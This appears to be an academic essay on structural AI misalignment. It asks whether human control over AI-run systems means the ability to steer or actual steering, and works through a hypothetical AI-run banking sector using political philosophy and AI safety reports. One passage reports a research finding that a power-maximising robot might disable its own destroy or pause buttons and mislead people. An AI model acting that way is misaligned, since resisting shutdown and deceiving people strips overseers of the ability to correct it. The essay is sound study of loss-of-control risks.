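# Unused Steering Capacity and Exercised Control in Judging Structural AI Misalignment

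## Two meanings of human control over an AI-run society

On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree on the principle that humans must always keep control of artificial intelligence. He was speaking to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the Prime Minister on behalf of the House of Commons. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Most people would probably agree with the principle, but the account of the speech in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) supports two readings of "control".

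Human control over an AI-run society can mean that people are able to steer it or that they actually do. The first of Burnham's four proposed guardrails uses the first meaning. It requires that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and "step in". A country could meet that standard for decades without anybody stepping in, so long as somebody could. Burnham also insisted that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which uses the second meaning, because a government that could shape AI but leaves it alone has not shaped it. The speech's central warning, that AI may soon improve itself "without human direction" and in ways nobody can "guarantee we could control", combines the two. The first phrase describes something people have stopped doing, and the second describes something they may no longer be able to do.

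The two readings lead to different policies. A ministry that mainly wants to be able to step in will pay for monitoring, a tested way of switching systems off, and people who know how to take over. A ministry that wants elected governments to shape society will reserve some decisions for people, even where machines would make them well. The difference hardly matters for a single chatbot, but it matters a good deal once AI systems run large parts of a society, nothing has gone visibly wrong, and people have lost the habit of intervening.

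### Drift that nobody intends

Structural AI misalignment occurs when a society's AI-run systems together produce outcomes people do not want, though no single system or person aims at them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make an influential argument that this could happen. They contrast it with the more familiar scenario in which AI systems abruptly seize power from humans.

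Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures today broadly give people what they want, and ask what keeps them doing so. Part of the answer is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They call the rest implicit alignment. These systems run on human labour and thought, so a system that fails people badly enough eventually stops working. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to work. An employer has to offer terms that somebody will accept. A song or a creed spreads only if people find it worth repeating. Nobody has to plan this, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

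If AI can do the work more cheaply, firms and governments come under pressure to replace people, and those that hold out fall behind. Implicit alignment weakens first. A state that raises most of its money by taxing the profits of AI companies has little financial reason to represent its citizens. Explicit control weakens as well. People influence companies through what they buy, and people whose labour nobody wants have less money to spend. They can still vote, but the same technology gives states new influence over what citizens believe and do, which makes it harder for citizens to organise around a demand. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can also spend some of the proceeds on changing policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy makes them richer still. Where a system already rewards conduct that is bad for people, AI systems may be better than people at earning those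 rewards.

All of this can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

The argument is a forecast built from mechanisms, and its key premise is hard to test because, by its own account, no society has yet done without human participation. History offers mixed support. Societies that depended on people for everything have still seized their property, revoked their rights and murdered them in large numbers, so depending on people is a weak guarantee of treating them well. Kulveit and colleagues grant this but reply that dependence at least set a minimum, since regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, and a society that runs on AI need not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they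 assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI. The later stages of the forecast, in which humans lose the means to sustain themselves and may die out, depend heavily on that assumption. The early stages, in which AI systems run one sector of the economy tolerably well and people have stopped intervening in it, depend on it much less, and they already raise a puzzle about control.

### Why the failure invites a definition in terms of steering

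Misalignment is easier to describe in a single AI system than in an economy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, counts a system as misaligned if its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society more broadly. It is debatable whether today's systems have goals in any deep sense, but the definition at least allows a system's goals to be compared with people's intentions. An economy doesn't allow that comparison, because thousands of firms and their software have goals but the economy as a whole has none that anyone could inspect and find to be wrong.

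An obvious alternative is to judge a society by whether people are getting what they want. Kulveit and colleagues start by calling a societal system aligned to the extent that it produces outcomes that satisfy human preferences. But results alone are a poor way to classify cases. People disagree about what they want, electorates sometimes knowingly choose a policy and regret it, and a society can get years of good results by luck. A recession under a government whose policy tools all work is a misfortune, perhaps a blunder, but it does not seem like the same kind of failure as a recession that nobody has any means of ending.

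The two recessions differ in whether people can put things right. One could therefore define structural misalignment as the loss of human steering. The final stage of Kulveit and colleagues' argument takes this form, with disempowered humans "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This definition can be applied without settling what people ought to want, and it explains why a bad outcome that people can reverse is less alarming than a milder one that they cannot. But it is ambiguous in the same way as Burnham's speech, because "humans steer" may mean that they could change course or that they are in fact directing events.

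*Steering capacity* is what a group of humans could bring about if it tried, even if it never does. *Exercised control* is the directing, correcting and deciding that humans actually do. Claims about steering capacity concern what would happen under conditions that may never arise, and they are vague unless they specify the group, the outcome and the time allowed. For example, a parliament may be able to change a lending rule within a year even though no individual borrower can get a refusal reversed. Exercised control is easier to document. An auditor can count the decisions people made and the machine outputs they overruled, but this doesn't establish whether those acts made any difference.

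Ordinary speech uses "control" for both the capacity to steer and the exercise of it, which usually does no harm because the two normally go together. Scholarly definitions can also blur the distinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, but an ability to set goals can go unused. All four combinations of having or lacking each kind of control occur in everyday life, and four people in vehicles can illustrate them.

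| | Directing events | Not directing events |
|---|---|---|
| Able to change course | A driver on a winding road | A driving instructor with a second brake pedal, during a lesson in which the learner makes no mistake |
| Unable to change course | A child turning the wheel of a fairground car that runs on a track | A passenger in the cabin of an airliner |

The fairground car only loosely fits the description "exercised control", because the track determines where the car goes and the child's steering has no effect. The table includes it because many office workers are in the child's position. For example, an official may have to sign every file that a computer sends, with no time to read the files and no authority to refuse one. This is *nominal control*, a formal right or routine of approval that makes no difference to what happens. A survey that counted signatures would greatly overstate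 human control in that office.

The table also shows that we can learn little about people's control by watching them. The instructor and the airline passenger both sit still for an hour. The driver and the child both turn a wheel at every bend, and both vehicles go round. To tell the rows apart, we have to know what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, and an uneventful history does not show that.

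### Passive and active loss of control

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes active from passive loss of control. Loss of control is active when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. It is passive when people hand important decisions to AI systems and meaningful oversight lapses, though the systems do not resist.

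Structural misalignment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is mainly a passive loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts passively ceding control as a form of losing it. One route it lists is gradual, with AI systems coming to hold more and more economic, cultural and governmental influence.

The passive category, however, covers losses of both steering capacity and exercised control, which the table separates. In one version of the 2025 report's scenario, the AI systems' decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for people to oversee properly, so people have lost some of their steering capacity. In another version, people stop overseeing the systems because they trust them and nobody requires them to check. Those people have given up exercised control, and it is an open question whether they could easily resume it. The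 2026 report uses a stricter definition, under which control is lost only if regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. By that definition, people who had merely stopped checking might still have control, or they might find when they tried to use it that they had lost it years earlier.

Research has done little to settle which. The 2025 report acknowledges that passive loss of control has received particularly limited study, and its 2026 successor concentrates on the active kind. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, where they grade the quality of 19 recent empirical studies and leave the passive pathways out of scope. This focus is understandable, since an AI system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that people have merely neglected. But it means the best-organised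 body of evidence on loss of control offers little about a society that has stopped exercising control over AI systems that don't resist it.

### Forty banks and a power nobody has used

In a hypothetical country with 40 banks, the banks' AI systems decide nearly all loans. Chin and colleagues list credit approval among the decisions that machine-learning models already make in real time. A law gives the financial regulator the power to suspend the systems and restore human underwriting within 30 days, so that people again judge whether an applicant is likely to repay and on what terms to lend. In ten years the regulator has never used this power.

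The case could involve structural misalignment. Each bank tunes its system to its own returns. If all 40 systems come to favor the same kind of borrower, a whole trade or town could lose access to credit without any bank wanting this or any system being faulty. The case is designed to leave open whether this has happened. The question is whether this society still steers its credit system.

There is a decent case that humans still control the country's credit. The statute is in force, it names an authority and a deadline, and people don't surrender an arrangement by leaving it alone while it works. A driving instructor doesn't lose control of the car whenever the learner drives well. There is also a decent case that humans have lost control. For ten years no human has decided how credit in this country should flow. The officials who drafted the power may have retired, and the banks may no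 longer employ anyone who could underwrite a loan by hand. The regulator's inaction is equally consistent with a decade of careful annual reviews that found nothing to correct and a decade in which nobody looked.

On the first of three competing views, a society steers its credit system as long as it could suspend the AI systems and return their work to people, even if it never does. On the second, control must be exercised, so people who have directed nothing about credit for ten years are not steering it, whatever the statute permits. On the third, unused power counts as control when it shapes behaviour, so the regulator's power is a form of control only if the banks lend differently because of it.

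People could settle part of the disagreement by agreeing to use a different word for each meaning of "control". The rest is about three more substantive questions.

One question is what it takes for a society to be able to choose. An instructor can act alone by pressing a pedal. In the lending case, a regulator has to notice a problem and decide to act, ministers have to stick with the decision while credit tightens, 40 banks have to comply, and there have to be several thousand underwriters. Each of them might be able to do their part while the country as a whole could not act because they failed to coordinate. If ability requires all this, formal power may fall well short of it, and the view that ability is enough sets a much stricter standard than it first appears to.

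Another question is how anyone could assess a capacity that nobody uses. The surest test of the regulator's power would be to use it, but that would disrupt lending for a month or more. If there are less disruptive tests that people can trust, it becomes more reasonable to rely on capacity alone. Without them, anyone who defends relying on capacity is asking the public to accept the 30-day figure untested.

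Disuse may destroy the capacity to steer. Underwriters who never assess loans may forget how, and a regulator that has not intervened in living memory may lack the staff and standing to start. If this decay is fast and hard to prevent, the first two views nearly agree in practice, because a society could keep its ability to steer only by continuing to steer at least some of the time. If the decay is slow, or if occasional drills can stop it, a society could leave nearly all its lending to machines for a very long time and still be able to take it back.

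## The view that being able to change course is enough

On the capacity view, the country with 40 banks still steers its credit system because its regulator could suspend the banks' AI systems and have people deciding loans again within 30 days. The regulator has not done this in ten years, but it still could. Defenders of the view can start from the common observation that people have a great deal of power they aren't using.

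### Power, its use and its ingredients

The political theorist Peter Morriss developed this point in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), building on work by the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Morriss described two mistakes: the *exercise fallacy*, which is equating a power with its use, and the *vehicle fallacy*, which is equating a power with the resources that confer it. Whisky in a sealed bottle has the power to make someone drunk, so that power can't consist in actually intoxicating anyone. The power is also distinct from the alcohol in the whisky. The alcohol explains the power, but the same amount can make one person drunk and barely affect another.

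Having a power is different from using it. A locksmith keeps the ability to open locks after going home for the evening. We need this distinction to make sense of blame. If a swimmer drowns while a lifeguard sits and watches, we blame the lifeguard but not a bystander who couldn't swim, because only the lifeguard could have helped. Likewise, if credit dries up in a farming town while the regulator does nothing, people will want to know whether it could have acted. Saying that the regulator had no control because it exercised none gives it an excuse for not acting.

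Defenders of the capacity view should worry about the vehicle fallacy more than their opponents do. A statute and a list of retired underwriters are both vehicles, and having them doesn't show that the regulator can restore human lending, just as having a fire engine doesn't show that a town can put out fires. Morriss also distinguished ability from "ableness", his term for what people can do with the means and opportunities they actually have. An underwriter who knows how to judge an applicant but cannot get the applicant's records has the ability without the ableness. Steering capacity should mean ableness, because a country can't take back its credit system with skills it has no chance to apply.

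Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that treating resources as power is not a fallacy if one measures them relationally. A million pounds buys a lot of influence in a village where nobody else has savings and very little among billionaires, so a measure of money that accounts for its distribution comes close to a measure of power. Dowding also mentions studies of US state supreme courts which found that decisions go with the first voters more often when judges vote in order of seniority than when they vote in reverse or random order. Each judge on these courts has one vote, but its influence depends on when the others vote. Dowding concludes that strategic considerations belong in the concept of power.

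One could answer that an inventory this detailed is now a description of what people can do rather than a list of resources. That dispute hardly matters for the lending case. Whether two hundred bank supervisors are enough depends on how many banks would resist at once and how many underwriters are available to hire in the week when every bank needs them. But Dowding's position is more useful to anyone who has to judge a power that nobody has used, because an auditor can count the resources and see who holds them even though the suspension has never happened.

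### Slack reins

The most vivid argument for the capacity view comes from republicanism, a theory of freedom in political philosophy. People who oppose regulation often say that government should give the market free rein. Pettit (2009), in *Program for a Progressive Politics*, takes the metaphor literally. A rider can let the reins hang slack and let the horse pick its own path, but the horse is "still under the rider's control", because the rider can pull the reins if it goes the wrong way.

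The 40 lending systems have set their own course for ten years, and nobody has intervened. On the capacity view, humans are still in control as long as the regulator could intervene and the systems would change course in response.

Pettit himself, however, sympathizes with the horse. Republicans hold that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with them with impunity, even if that person is kind and never interferes. One of Pettit's examples is a debtor who depends on the whims of a bank manager. Suppose that a single company supplies the model that all 40 banks use, and that it could quietly instruct the model to refuse loans to any trade, region or political movement. It has never done this and has no plans to. By Pettit's reasoning, the company still has control over the borrowers, who are therefore unfree.

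It is less clear that the AI systems themselves could dominate people. According to *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, a defence of the republican position, only interference that comes from intentional action threatens freedom in the relevant sense, so an earthquake dominates nobody. An AI system that could withhold credit to get its way might count as dominating people. Forty systems that deprive a town of credit as a by-product of pursuing returns look more like the earthquake. The republican argument therefore applies more easily to the owners of AI than to drift that nobody intends.

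The capacity view has to be applied consistently, even when the result is not reassuring. An official who cites an unused power of suspension as proof that the public is in charge has to accept that the supplier's unused power to cut people off puts the supplier in charge too. Since both may have control in this sense, what matters is who would prevail if they used their powers against each other, and Dowding's relational way of measuring resources becomes hard to avoid.

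The argument also applies less evenly than the image of the rider suggests. One party can dominate another just by having power over it, without using that power. Pettit sets a higher standard for a people's control of its government, which requires citizens to be "able and ready to contest government", to keep themselves informed, and to support the groups that bring challenges. This asymmetry seems right, because people exposed to a power have to worry about what its holder might do, while people who rely on a power need to know that its holder would act when needed. Pettit's argument therefore strongly supports the capacity view when it says that a company has power over borrowers, but gives much less support when it says that the public has power over the company.

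### The contented principal

Suppose a retired teacher hands his savings to a fund manager. He tells her to avoid tobacco shares, and he can dismiss her at a week's notice. For twenty years he reads her statements, finds nothing to object to and leaves her alone. It would be odd to say that he has lost control of his money because she is good at her job. It would be even odder to measure his control by how often he corrects her, because hiring a worse manager would then increase it.

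Much of the control people have over their affairs is an unused ability to intervene, and it has to be, because nobody has time to supervise everyone who works for them. If the banks' AI systems lend the way the country wants, the regulator will have no interventions on record because none were needed.

The example depends on the teacher reading the statements, being able to recognise a tobacco company in them, and having other managers to go to. If the statements were unintelligible, or every other manager had left the business, he might be just as contented and his savings might do just as well, but he could no longer do anything if they didn't. On the capacity view, he would then have lost control. The view requires more than being well served, which is one reason to take it seriously. A defender of AI-run lending who cites only the satisfaction of borrowers has offered no evidence about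 control.

Delegation also raises the question of when someone must be able to change course. Pettit uses Ulysses as an example of interference without domination, because his sailors keep him tied to the mast on his own terms. In the story, Ulysses has also ordered them to ignore him if he begs for release. He can't change anything while the ship passes the Sirens, yet he seems to be in control of the voyage in a way that a kidnapped passenger isn't. The capacity view can account for this by specifying when he is able to choose, which is before he is tied up and again after he is released. A society might sensibly bind itself in the same way, for example by forbidding ministers to meddle with lending before an election. It would be in a different position if it bound itself without telling anyone when to lift the restriction.

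### What official texts mean by control

The wording of laws and expert reports on AI mostly favours the capacity view. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use, in the wording given by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to decide against using the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. These are all abilities, so a bank could meet every requirement even if its overseers had never reversed a refusal.

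Under the same list, overseers must be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. This is a small concession to the other side, because overseers may leave their power to override unused either because the machine is right or because they have stopped thinking.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. After delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include scoring individuals' creditworthiness. The start date for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers is 2 August 2028. Systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that installed a lending system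 in the summer of 2027 and left its design largely alone could run it for years without Article 14 applying.

The glossary of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the "ability to influence the behaviour of a system in a desired way", including by adjusting or halting it. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This standard is much more lenient than Article 14, which requires people who can stop a system while it is running. Suppose the regulator could no longer restore human lending in 30 days but could certainly do it in three years by training new underwriters. It would still have a clear path back, so its position would not meet the glossary's definition of loss of control.

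ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes loss of control, as one of four categories of systemic risk that need particular attention. Companies that sign the code have to identify such risks from their own models. The European Commission explains that the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The code therefore covers models individually, as Article 14 does with systems. Forty banks could each have a flawless stop button for their AI system without anyone having checked whether the country could stop all forty systems and still have enough people to make loans.

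The pattern has exceptions. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* describes a "human in the loop" as someone who reviews and approves actions before a system carries them out, which is exercised control. It also defines collective autonomy as a group's effective capacity to form shared goals and act on them, with meaningful options and without undue outside influence. This is closer to a society's steering capacity than the definition of control is, and it adds a requirement missing from Article 14, that the group be able to work out what it wants.

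### Putting a number on unused power

None of these definitions helps much in working out how much control people have. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a way to calculate it that puts the capacity view in mathematical form. They want an AI agent, which they call the robot, to increase human power, so they need a way to measure that power. Without knowing or guessing what anybody wants, the robot calculates how many different things each person could bring about, and an option counts the same whether or not anyone ever takes it.

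The calculation for one person begins with a list of goals that the person might have. A goal is a set of possible states of the world, which the person either reaches or doesn't. For each goal, the robot estimates the probability *v* that the person would reach it if they pursued it. The estimate allows for human weakness. The model human acts partly from habit, makes mistakes, may be wrong about what other people will do, and plans cautiously, as though the robot might take the worst action it hasn't committed itself to avoiding. The robot then raises each probability to a fixed power, here 2, adds the results together and takes the logarithm to base 2:

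power = log₂(*v*₁² + *v*₂² + *v*₃² + …)

The result is in bits. Someone who can be sure of reaching whichever of two goals they choose has one bit of power, and someone with four such options has two bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. Two certain options contribute 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results, contributes only 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives zero bits. The exponent doesn't have to be 2, but it must be greater than 1 for reliability to count in this way.

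In this example, an official at the regulator might want any one of three things by the end of the year. The chances below are invented. They don't add up to 1, because each is the chance of success if the official tried for that goal.

| Possible goal | Chance today | Squared | Chance after rehearsals | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending carries on as it is | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Small farms get easier credit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
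| People decide all loans again | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Sum | | 1.26 | | 1.89 |
| Power in bits | | 0.33 | | 0.92 |

Today the official scores a third of a bit, against a maximum of 1.58 bits for three certain options. Rehearsing the return to human lending nearly triples the score, even if the official prefers to leave lending alone for the rest of their career. An official who could do nothing, in a country where lending was certain to continue as it is, would score log₂ 1, which is zero. If each of the three results instead had a one-third chance whatever the official did, the sum would be 3 × ⅑ = ⅓ and the score would be −1.58 bits, so an outcome left to chance counts as worse than a known result the official can't change.

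To combine people, the robot adds up one divided by each person's sum and tries to keep the total low. If a bank executive has a sum of 8, or three bits, and the official has 1.26, the total is about 0.92. Doubling the executive's sum to 16 would lower the total to 0.86, whereas the official's rehearsals would lower it to 0.65. The total therefore falls much more when the robot gives power to someone who has little of it. To combine moments in time, the robot applies an exponent slightly above 1 to each moment's total, which favours a steady level of human power over a mixture of great freedom and helplessness. It then adds up the results over the future, giving later moments slightly less weight.

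Heitzig and Potham tested this measure in a gridworld, a small simulated floor plan of square cells. A locked door stood between a simulated human and a green square the human wanted to reach. The robot had no information about this goal and treated every open cell as something the human might want. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then get out of the way. The steps that opened up new cells raised the human's power most, and because of how the measure is defined, they would have done so even for a human who preferred to stay put. This is a nice but very small result, showing that the measure can produce sensible help in a world with one human, one robot and one door.

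Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the measure a firmer basis by setting out conditions that a measure of power should meet and proving which formulas satisfy them. For example, adding an unreachable goal to the list must not change a person's power, and a person's power in two unconnected parts of life must add up. Together with a few others, these conditions require the logarithm-of-a-sum form and an exponent above 1, for which the paper suggests 2. The new version takes its model of human behaviour as given and discounts goals that take longer to reach. It also requires that every state of the world already satisfy at least one possible goal. That goal contributes a full 1 to the sum, so individual power can no longer be negative. The paper contains no experiment and leaves testing to a companion paper.

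One of its results shows how much the measure's protection of a person's last real choice depends on a single parameter. If everyone starts with one two-way choice, then at the value of 1 used in the gridworld, no gain to one other person can make up for taking somebody's choice away, but large gains to two others can. Protecting that choice against gains to a million others would take a value of about 20, by Heitzig and Potham's formula. Choosing the value is a moral decision about minorities that can't be derived from the mathematics.

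The measure also reveals a problem with the capacity view. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It will usually disable the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help. It will usually leave the pause button working, but not if people seem too likely to press it or if their power depends too heavily on the robot's help. A robot that maximised human power might therefore take the pause button away from a society that relies on AI for nearly everything, even though such a society has the most reason to want one. The robot might also mislead people about one another's likely behaviour if true beliefs would leave them able to achieve less. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge these possibilities and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

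Power to attain goals in general is different from power over the AI systems. A person who can easily get a mortgage, a diagnosis and a holiday scores well, even if nobody can alter the systems that provide them and the person would be helpless without those systems. To measure steering capacity, one would have to restrict the list to goals about how the systems behave, as the official's table does, and score groups as well as individuals, which the 2026 paper mentions only as an alternative. Both changes are possible, but somebody would then have to decide which goals go on the list, and much of the disagreement about what counts as steering would become disagreement about which goals to include.

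### A power that nobody would use

A natural objection is that a capacity does not protect anyone if nobody would ever use it. Suppose that every director the regulator is likely to have thinks a suspension would be worse than any failure it could cure. Even though the statute is in force, the rehearsals go well, and the official's 0.92 bits are honestly calculated, a farmer refused by all 40 systems is as badly off as a farmer in a country with no such power.

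Defenders of the capacity view should concede that the capacity to change course isn't protecting this farmer. They can still deny that the country has lost control, because its problem is of a different kind and has a different remedy. If the regulator can suspend the systems but won't, farmers can campaign, sue, or vote for a government that will appoint a new director, who would inherit the power to suspend them and could use it within the month. If the regulator can't suspend them, even a sympathetic director would first have to rebuild a profession. A definition of structural misalignment that ignored this difference would treat an unwilling regulator and a powerless one as the same case.

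Republicans have faced a mirror image of this objection. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general who spent the 1990s keeping a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. The general never fired them, and Gaus, who was within range, had never heard of him. Gaus found it counterintuitive that his freedom should have increased when the general gave the missiles up. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts that conclusion, on the grounds that only the general's own inclinations stopped him from firing, so the people in range were exposed to his power. On this view, the case reveals a gap in the institutions that should have protected them. If that is right, a power can be real and important even if its holder would never use it, and consistency suggests saying the same of the regulator's power.

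But consistency supports only half of the defenders' case. Even a remote chance that the general might change his mind is a good reason to take away the missiles, while a farmer has little reason to feel safe because of a remote chance that the regulator will change its mind.

The defenders' reply also weakens when the unwillingness is harder to remove. One stubborn director is easy to replace. But if the appointment rules screen out every candidate who would order a suspension, or if the banks can veto any who remain, it becomes doubtful that the country could suspend the systems if it chose, because it has no way to make that choice. Some people would therefore add willingness to the definition and require standby control, in which the holders of a power are disposed to use it when things go badly. The plain capacity view doesn't require this, but it does have to show that the country could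 find a regulator willing to act, as well as underwriters able to lend.

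## The view that control must be exercised

In the country with 40 banks, nobody has directed credit for ten years, so on the exercise view nobody has been steering it. This view need not commit Morriss's exercise fallacy, the mistake of equating a power with its use. A defender can grant that the regulator has the power to suspend the AI systems and still deny that having the power amounts to control. Political scientists and philosophers have given four different arguments for that denial. They don't all support the same conclusion, and two of them conflict.

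### Unused power as an untested claim

The political scientist Robert Dahl wanted a concept of power that researchers could apply to actual governments. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but most people would think him ill if he took the credit. A policeman who turns traffic left or right at a junction where it ordinarily goes straight on does have power over it. On Dahl's definition, one person, A, has as much power over another, B, as A can use to change what B does. The amount of power is a difference between two probabilities:

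M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A doesn't. If the US Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes when the president appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance otherwise, the president's power over that vote is 0.3. The man on the street corner has zero power over the drivers, because they are equally likely to keep right whether he speaks or not.

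Dahl treats patronage, a veto and personal charm as bases of power rather than power itself, and he calls a base "inert" until somebody exploits it. The regulator's statute is also a base. To calculate the regulator's M, we would need the chance that people will be deciding loans again 30 days after a suspension order, and nobody has ever issued one. The ten years of records are therefore consistent with both an official's estimate of 0.9 and a sceptic's estimate of 0.2.

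Dahl was harder on untested claims a year later in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), which criticized writers who held that a small elite ran American communities or the whole country. If the supposed elite lost a public fight, a believer could always say that other people behind it were the real rulers, and no evidence could refute this. Dahl also warned against confusing a group's potential for control with its actual control, since a group with enormous resources may never agree on how to use them. The same objection applies to reassuring claims such as "We could take credit back if we had to", because people can keep saying this through a decade in which nobody has to try.

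This is a good reason to distrust unused powers, but it concerns evidence, and a power that nobody has tested may still be real. Dahl's definition contains the word "can", so a president who never goes on television might still have a high M. Dahl's argument implies that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims to have the power.

### Deciding as a part of freedom

Charles Taylor gave the exercise view a basis that doesn't depend on what researchers can observe. In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985, first published in 1979), he distinguished opportunity concepts of freedom from exercise concepts. People are free under an opportunity concept if enough options are open to them, whether or not they take any, but under an exercise concept they are free only to the extent that they have shaped their own lives.

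Taylor's argument starts from obstacles inside a person. An irrational fear of public speaking can keep someone out of a career they would love. Nothing external stops them, but they are hardly free to pursue that career. To see that the fear is an obstacle, they have to work out which of their motives they endorse, and the ability to do this doesn't help until they use it. Taylor therefore holds that a fully free person must be "actually exercising self-understanding", as quoted in *Freedom Properly Understood*.

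A society can have the same trouble. Suppose people in the lending country never discuss what credit is for, such as whether it should keep small farms going or go wherever it earns the most. They might have a flawless power of suspension and still be unable to tell whether lending had drifted from what they wanted, because they had never formed a view about it. They need to think and decide, but this need not lead to any intervention. A regulator that asks each year what lending should achieve, checks the results and leaves the systems alone has exercised control in something like Taylor's sense, even though the banks' behaviour might show no change.

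Isaiah Berlin warned, in a passage quoted in *Freedom Properly Understood*, that theories of this kind let anyone who claims to know people's "real" selves ignore their actual wishes and bully them in the name of their freedom. A ministry could tell contented borrowers that they weren't truly governing themselves, and then make their decisions for them. Taylor replied that no official body could know enough to correct people in this way. That seems right, but it leaves nobody to judge whether a public has thought hard enough about credit. Also, not every account of positive freedom requires that control be exercised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes positive liberty as the possibility, or the fact, of acting so as to take control of one's life.

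Patchen Markell put the case in more political terms in *The Insufficiency of Non-Domination* (2008), a critique of Pettit's republicanism. Pettit's main concern is whether anyone holds unchecked power over people. Markell argues that even when nobody does, people can object that others have displaced them from an activity in which they had a part. He calls this usurpation, and it deprives people of involvement. If the lending systems are fair, the law binds their owners tightly, and every borrower can appeal, then nobody dominates the borrowers. But the branch managers and local business people who used to argue about which firms deserved a chance no longer have a part in those decisions.

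However, Markell's argument only partly supports the exercise view, because he associates control with non-domination and treats involvement as a separate concern. One can accept his whole argument and conclude that people in an AI-run society have lost something valuable other than control.

### The good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill rejected the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot could be relied on to be good, calling it a "radical and most pernicious misconception". To govern well alone, a despot would need correct and detailed information about every branch of the administration in every district. Mill thought this barely imaginable but granted it for the sake of argument. A large network of AI systems might come closer to it than any king did, so the rest of his argument is less hypothetical than it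 was.

Mill thinks people under such a government would be mentally passive, because few people work hard at public questions unless their conclusions might have some effect. They would also care less, since "the food of feeling is action", and would come to accept bad policy as they accept bad weather. His remedy is practice in public duties, without which people resemble "a flock of sheep innocently nibbling the grass side by side". He argues that serving on a jury or in a parish office makes people weigh interests other than their own, and he credits the popular courts and assembly of Athens with raising the intellect of the average citizen.

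The benefit comes only from taking part, so a citizen who is eligible for jury service but never serves learns nothing from it. In the lending country, a panel of borrowers that decided a few hundred disputed refusals a year would provide some of what Mill wanted, even if machines decided every other application.

Mill's evidence is a broad comparison of free peoples with the subjects of despots, who differed in many other ways too. People who no longer argue about loans may also put the effort into something else. More importantly, later in the same book Mill draws a "radical distinction between controlling the business of government and actually doing it", and says that a body's control is often better the less it tries to do itself. His case against the good despot is a strong reason to keep citizens practised at governing, but it doesn't prove that a society has lost control of whatever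 it leaves to others.

### A learner with a silent instructor

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described cases in which people exercise control without having any alternative. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black watches Jones and will force him only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided doing it, yet he seems fully responsible, because Black played no part in what happened.

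John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of control on such cases in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In one of their examples, a learner drives a car with dual controls. She turns right because she wants to. If she had tried to go any other way, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car right himself. She lacks *regulative control*, the power to steer one way or another, but she has *guidance control*, because she guides the car herself. People can therefore direct events without being able to change course. The learner is a much better example of this than a child in a fairground car, whose wheel does nothing.

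Guidance control requires that the process leading to the action be the agent's own and respond to reasons. The learner must decide in a way that would lead them to recognise a sensible range of reasons for turning left and, if the instructor did not intervene, to act on a good enough reason in at least some circumstances.

Philosophers still dispute these cases. David Widerker and Robert Kane asked how Black could know in advance what Jones would decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, people who think freedom requires an open future will deny that Jones decided freely, but if it doesn't, Jones can still decide otherwise.

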